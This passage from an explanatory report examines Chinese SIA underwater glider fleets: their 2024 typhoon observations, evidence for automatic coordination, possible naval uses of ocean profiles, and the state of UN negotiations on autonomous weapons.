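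Most encounters between gliders and typhoons must have depended on where the gliders already were. A typhoon moving at 15 km an hour covers 360 km in a day, about twelve times as far as a glider. With a good forecast, operators could move a glider perhaps 100 km in the three or four days before a storm arrived. The team counted a glider as having observed a typhoon if the glider came within 100 km of the centre at about the right time, a test the team could apply afterwards. An eighth typhoon, Toraji, passed the edge of the network and produced no useful match.

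Currents also strongly affected where the gliders went. Most travelled 2 to 4 km between surfacings, which were usually about four hours apart, but a few travelled less than 1 km and others as far as 17 km. Covering 17 km in four hours requires a speed of about 1.2 metres a second, four times a glider's normal speed. Qi and colleagues describe the movement as "relatively controlled in time and random in space". They suggest that some unusually long or short dives may reflect lost communications, or gliders diving deeper to escape currents. If gliders did dive deeper for that reason, the decision was made onboard, but by one vehicle about its own safety.

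In the public review of *High-resolution dataset of 2024 typhoons in the northern South China Sea*, one anonymous referee called the number of observations near tropical cyclones "historically unequalled". Another wrote in July 2026 that the deployment layout, the navigation strategy and the role of each type of vehicle were "largely absent" from the paper. The authors replied in September that they had added the deployment design and observation strategies to a revised version.

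The referees also questioned some of the ocean findings. A glider keeps moving while a storm passes, so it may enter an eddy or cross a front at the same moment, and the difference between two places can look like a change over time. A fleet of gliders holding known positions would have less of this problem, because neighbouring gliders could show which changes were local. One referee also saw no sign of rising water where the authors had reported it. The authors have since toned down some of their interpretations.

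### How other fleets compare

He, Zhang and colleagues write in their September 2026 review, *Underwater glider fleet control and applications*, that gliders have "evolved into cooperative observation networks". They divide the uses of fleets into observing the ocean and detecting targets. The review covers coordination, task allocation and communication between gliders, as well as control systems on shore, so readers can infer little from the word "network" about where decisions are made.

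The 2024 fleet stands out for its size. The 2006 Monterey Bay experiment had ten gliders, and the Pioneer Array, an ocean observatory off the US east coast, launched four in spring 2026. Mixed fleets were in use long before SIA's. In *Heterogeneous formation control technology for unmanned marine vehicles*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list an American programme that ran from 1990 to 2005 and used REMUS AUVs along with two kinds of glider.

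The published evidence of coordination is still much stronger for Monterey Bay than for the SIA deployments described here, none of which has a comparable account of the control rule, how the formation behaved in currents or how the pilots intervened.

Planned tracks can serve a scientific purpose, so they are not in themselves a sign of poor engineering. The Pioneer gliders also follow them. According to *Pioneer Array Gliders Deployed to Expand Regional Ocean Coverage* (Coogan, 2026), each glider patrols its track for about three months, and the observatory's designers placed the tracks to fill the gaps between fixed moorings. Sending a glider back along the same line helps scientists see whether the water has changed since the previous month. More autonomy could make their data harder to compare.

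### Looking for coordination in the data

The accuracy of a temperature profile doesn't depend on whether a scientist, a program on shore or a neighbouring glider set the glider's heading. Dense coverage is also weak evidence of coordination, because enough gliders with sensible starting positions can cover an eddy well on independent tracks, particularly if the eddy stays still, as it did in 2017.

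The gliders' movements are better evidence of whether coordination was automatic. Suppose three gliders are following one another around an eddy, 20 km apart, and a current sets the middle one back by 5 km. If each glider is following its own track, the gap ahead of the middle one grows to 25 km, the gap behind it shrinks to 15 km, and both stay that way until a current or a new order changes them. If the gliders share a control rule, the other two adjust their courses over the next few dives until the gaps are even again. Repeated corrections of this kind, made faster than people were likely to be rewriting the orders, would be good evidence of automatic coordination, though they would not show whether the program was running on shore or on the gliders.

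Some of the data for such a test may already be public. Qiu and colleagues state that their data files include each vehicle's serial number, waypoints, times and positions. If the waypoints are the targets given to the gliders, rather than a record of where they went, anyone could check how often the targets changed and whether one glider's target changed after another glider was delayed. The 2017, 2019 and 2020 campaigns, with at least ten gliders each, would be the obvious places to start.

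## Military use and the debate over autonomous swarms

A fleet that maps an eddy can also be useful to a navy, and SIA does not hide its defence work. But the public record of that work consists mostly of research aims, a prize and general remarks in reviews.

### What SIA lists among its aims

The Center of Marine Information Technology and Engineering, one of SIA's marine departments, has a separate heading for swarm technology on its web page, covering underwater networking, cooperative control and swarm intelligence. Elsewhere it lists autonomous command, target identification and tracking, and large-displacement AUVs. It also works on "underwater pre-deployed systems", presumably equipment left on the seabed until needed. The centre says it has made an important contribution to national defence and cites a first prize in the National Defense Science and Technology Progress Award.

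The prize is the strongest evidence here, because it suggests the centre finished something that defence officials valued. However, the centre gives neither the year nor the project, so the winning work could have been a single vehicle or a seabed system. The research topics are weaker evidence because they show what the department wants to work on or get funding for, and the centre lists no trial or date for any of the swarm topics. Under achievements, it describes its deep-sea and long-range AUVs but no swarm, and it does not mention weapons on the page.

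### Two reviews, ten years apart

SIA engineers Feng, Li and Xu (2011), in *The Next Generation of Unmanned Marine Vehicles*, named military applications as one of the four largest sources of demand, along with energy production, seabed communications and ocean science. They also cited military experts who expected unmanned boats to fight alongside drones, ground vehicles and underwater robots. But they wrote that the world had only about 100 types of AUV at the time, half of them test beds, and that these could do little except move around and collect information.

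Feng and his co-authors placed swarms at the frontier of research. They identified three core problems of autonomy: replanning during a mission, responding to threats, and distributed control of several AUVs. They wrote that cooperation would also let a vehicle in trouble get help from the others. Batteries also limited an AUV's range, speed and payload. Crews launched and recovered the vehicles largely by hand, and the danger of doing this in rough seas held back their wider use.

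The 2011 review also recommended measuring autonomy, using a standard from the American standards body ASTM. It has three scales:

| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and planning | 0: carries out direct commands | 5: weighs several goals against one another |
| Awareness of the situation | 0: collects raw sensor data | 6: recognises intent |
| External interaction | 0: continuous remote operation | 3: fully autonomous operation |

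A glider that follows a fixed list of waypoints would score only 1 for planning, however long it stays out of contact. None of the scales measures cooperation between vehicles, so an AUV working alone could get the highest score on all three.

Ten years later, in *Heterogeneous oceanographic exploration system based on USV and AUV*, Xu and Jiang (2021) reviewed systems in which an unmanned boat does some of a crewed ship's work by giving AUVs their positions and relaying messages. The company Ocean Infinity paired each AUV with its own boat and could run up to eight AUVs at once. In a Japanese project, a single boat guided four AUVs during a sea trial in September 2017. The SIA work in the review was smaller in scale and included a lake experiment in which an unmanned boat followed an AUV.

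Even the most advanced of these systems followed routes that people had set before the vehicles entered the water. Xu and Jiang considered the core problem to be getting the vehicles to make decisions themselves. They found that most methods for keeping formation and for "cooperative hunting", in which several AUVs close in on a moving target, had been tested only in simulation. They attributed this to the cost of experiments and the unpredictability of the sea.

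Since then, SIA's fleets have clearly grown, but it is less clear that they have become more autonomous. The institute's largest documented glider fleet grew from 12 vehicles in 2017 to 62 in 2024. Its 2026 study of AUVs that bid for tasks addresses distributed control, but only in simulation. Progress elsewhere in China also looks incomplete. In *Development Status and Key Techniques for Cross-domain Swarm of Maritime Unmanned Systems* (2025), Yan and Guan, who work at two Chinese universities, reviewed swarms that combine aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles, and judged that the theory was still unfinished. One of their example missions is surrounding a moving underwater target.

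### Why navies want temperature and salinity

Navies find submarines mainly by sound. The speed of sound in the sea depends on temperature, salinity and pressure, and sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly. Xu and Jiang treat this as a problem for an AUV's own acoustic equipment. But it can help a submarine, because the bending leaves some parts of the sea almost silent, and a submarine there is hard to hear.

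The eddy that SIA's gliders mapped in 2017 was up to 3.5°C warmer and 0.4 psu saltier than usual. By a standard approximation, in water normally at about 20°C, the extra warmth speeds up sound by about 9 metres a second and the extra salt by only half a metre a second.

Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, and a change of only nine metres a second matters over a distance. When sound passes between layers of water, the cosine of its angle to the horizontal changes in proportion to its speed (Snell's law). Suppose a sound ray starts almost level in water where its speed is 1,529 metres a second, then enters cooler water below, where its speed is 1,520. The cosine falls from almost 1 to about 1,520/1,529, so the ray now points about 6.2 degrees downwards. If it kept that slope for 5 km, it would end up about 545 m deeper than a level ray.

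An oceanographer can therefore use a glider's profile to calculate the water's density and heat content, and a sonar operator can use the same profile to estimate where sound will carry. Feng and colleagues gave the maximum depth of conventional submarines as 300 m and of nuclear submarines as 600 m, so a Sea-Wing diving to 1,000 m covers their full depth range. SIA's gliders improved ocean forecasts in 2018, which would also mean better forecasts of sound speed. But temperature and salinity do not reveal where a submarine is. To find one, a fleet would need other sensors, such as hydrophones, and a way to distinguish a quiet vessel from background noise.

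Chinese military researchers work with Sea-Wing data. The 2024 typhoon dataset has a lead author at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. This does not show that the navy has used the profiles to hunt submarines, and navies also need typhoon forecasts. Some older Sea-Wing data is public, so foreign navies can use it too.

The United States Navy has gliders for the same purpose, and the name of one type, the Littoral Battlespace Sensing-Glider, shows the military interest. Ocean News' *Three Years After Capturing Navy Glider, China Reveals Boosted Glider Capacity* reports that China seized one of the navy's gliders on 15 December 2016 in international waters in the South China Sea, while an American survey ship was recovering it. China's defence ministry said its navy had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships, and China returned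 the glider within days.

Ocean News also cites a Forbes comparison that found Haiyi strikingly similar to the American glider. The likeness is weak evidence of copying or of a military role, because most gliders need a slim hull and a pair of wings. Small teams can monitor a fleet of the American gliders from desktop computers and pilot it over the web from anywhere in the world. A navy can evidently make good use of gliders that people direct from shore.

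### Would the methods work in a military fleet?

People who worry about military use can point out that the mathematics of coordination doesn't depend on the vehicles' purpose, so an assignment method works the same way whether an AUV will measure salinity at its position or listen for a submarine. Xu and Jiang discuss formation control and cooperative hunting together, and regard hunting as the more advanced form of cooperation. Practical experience also carries over, because a navy would need the same kinds of trained pilots, spare parts and reliable satellite links that keep 62 gliders working through a typhoon season.

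The main objection is that the hardest parts of a military mission have no equivalent in ocean science. An eddy drifts slowly, whereas a submarine can try to escape and, even at 5 knots, covers more than 220 km a day, about seven times as far as a glider. A group of gliders could not surround it, however well they coordinated.

Secrecy makes coordination harder too. Feng and colleagues counted concealment among the advantages of AUVs, but a vehicle that sends an acoustic message, or surfaces to make a satellite call, risks being detected. A military group would probably have to manage with fewer messages than a scientific one. Duplicated tasks only wasted time in SIA's 2026 simulation, but armed vehicles with conflicting or outdated information could attack the wrong ship.

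These objections are strong against an armed swarm of gliders, but a navy can benefit from SIA's work without one. Gliders do not have to chase a submarine if they can wait where it is likely to pass. Officers on shore can choose their positions, so the gliders do not have to make decisions as a group. The argument about speed also leaves out AUVs, which can move faster than gliders, and the larger ones can carry more equipment.

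The case that SIA's research could transfer to military use is convincing for sensing but weak for armed swarms. SIA has already shown that it can keep a large glider fleet at sea under human direction, so a submarine-detection fleet mainly lacks a suitable sensor. An armed swarm would need weapons, reliable target recognition, and coordination that continues through long gaps in communication. SIA's published work on groups of vehicles does not report any weapons or any group that has coordinated at sea without a central controller.

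### Where the UN talks stand

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus. A group of government experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. Governments gave their views on the report the following week, at a United Nations meeting to prepare for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how people should control such weapons. Austria wanted negotiations on a new protocol and insisted that humans always remain in control. China welcomed the report and asked for a next step that everyone could accept, but did not commit itself for or against binding rules.

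The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites two EU diplomats who said Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted.

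States settled the final wording after a long night of bargaining. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is a critical account by a supporter of a treaty. Løvold writes that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts are to report back in 2028. The instrument may or may not be binding, and any member can still block it.

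An unarmed sensing fleet would probably fall outside such an instrument. The experts' December draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. Gliders that only take measurements have no weapon and cannot engage a target, even if they coordinate as a full swarm.

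The experts later revised this definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, their chair explained in September that it depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. Scientific origins would therefore not exempt a survey AUV that had been armed and given the ability to choose and attack targets. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have picked out and a whole category of targets. A system that chooses its own target within a category still counts as autonomous.

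The rules are difficult to apply when unarmed gliders supply information to an armed vehicle. If an officer studies the gliders' reports and orders an attack on a particular ship, a person has chosen the target. If software passes the reports straight to a weapon, which then selects and attacks a target, the gliders could count as part of the "functionally integrated combination". The gliders might be identical in both cases, so an inspector could not tell from the gliders alone whether the rules applied.

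Stricter rules would not necessarily keep autonomous weapons out of the sea. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as warships. An autonomous weapon aimed at a warship could therefore still be legal under this proposal, provided that its users could predict and limit its effects and kept it under human judgement and control.

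Control is especially difficult under water because a commander cannot call back a vehicle that is out of contact. Turkey stated in September that control need not mean constant, direct supervision, and that a system may navigate and protect itself within limits a person has already authorised. Under this view, a commander could exercise most of the control before launch. A government that wanted people to be able to stop an attack at any moment would have to require a working communication link, which submerged vehicles often lack.
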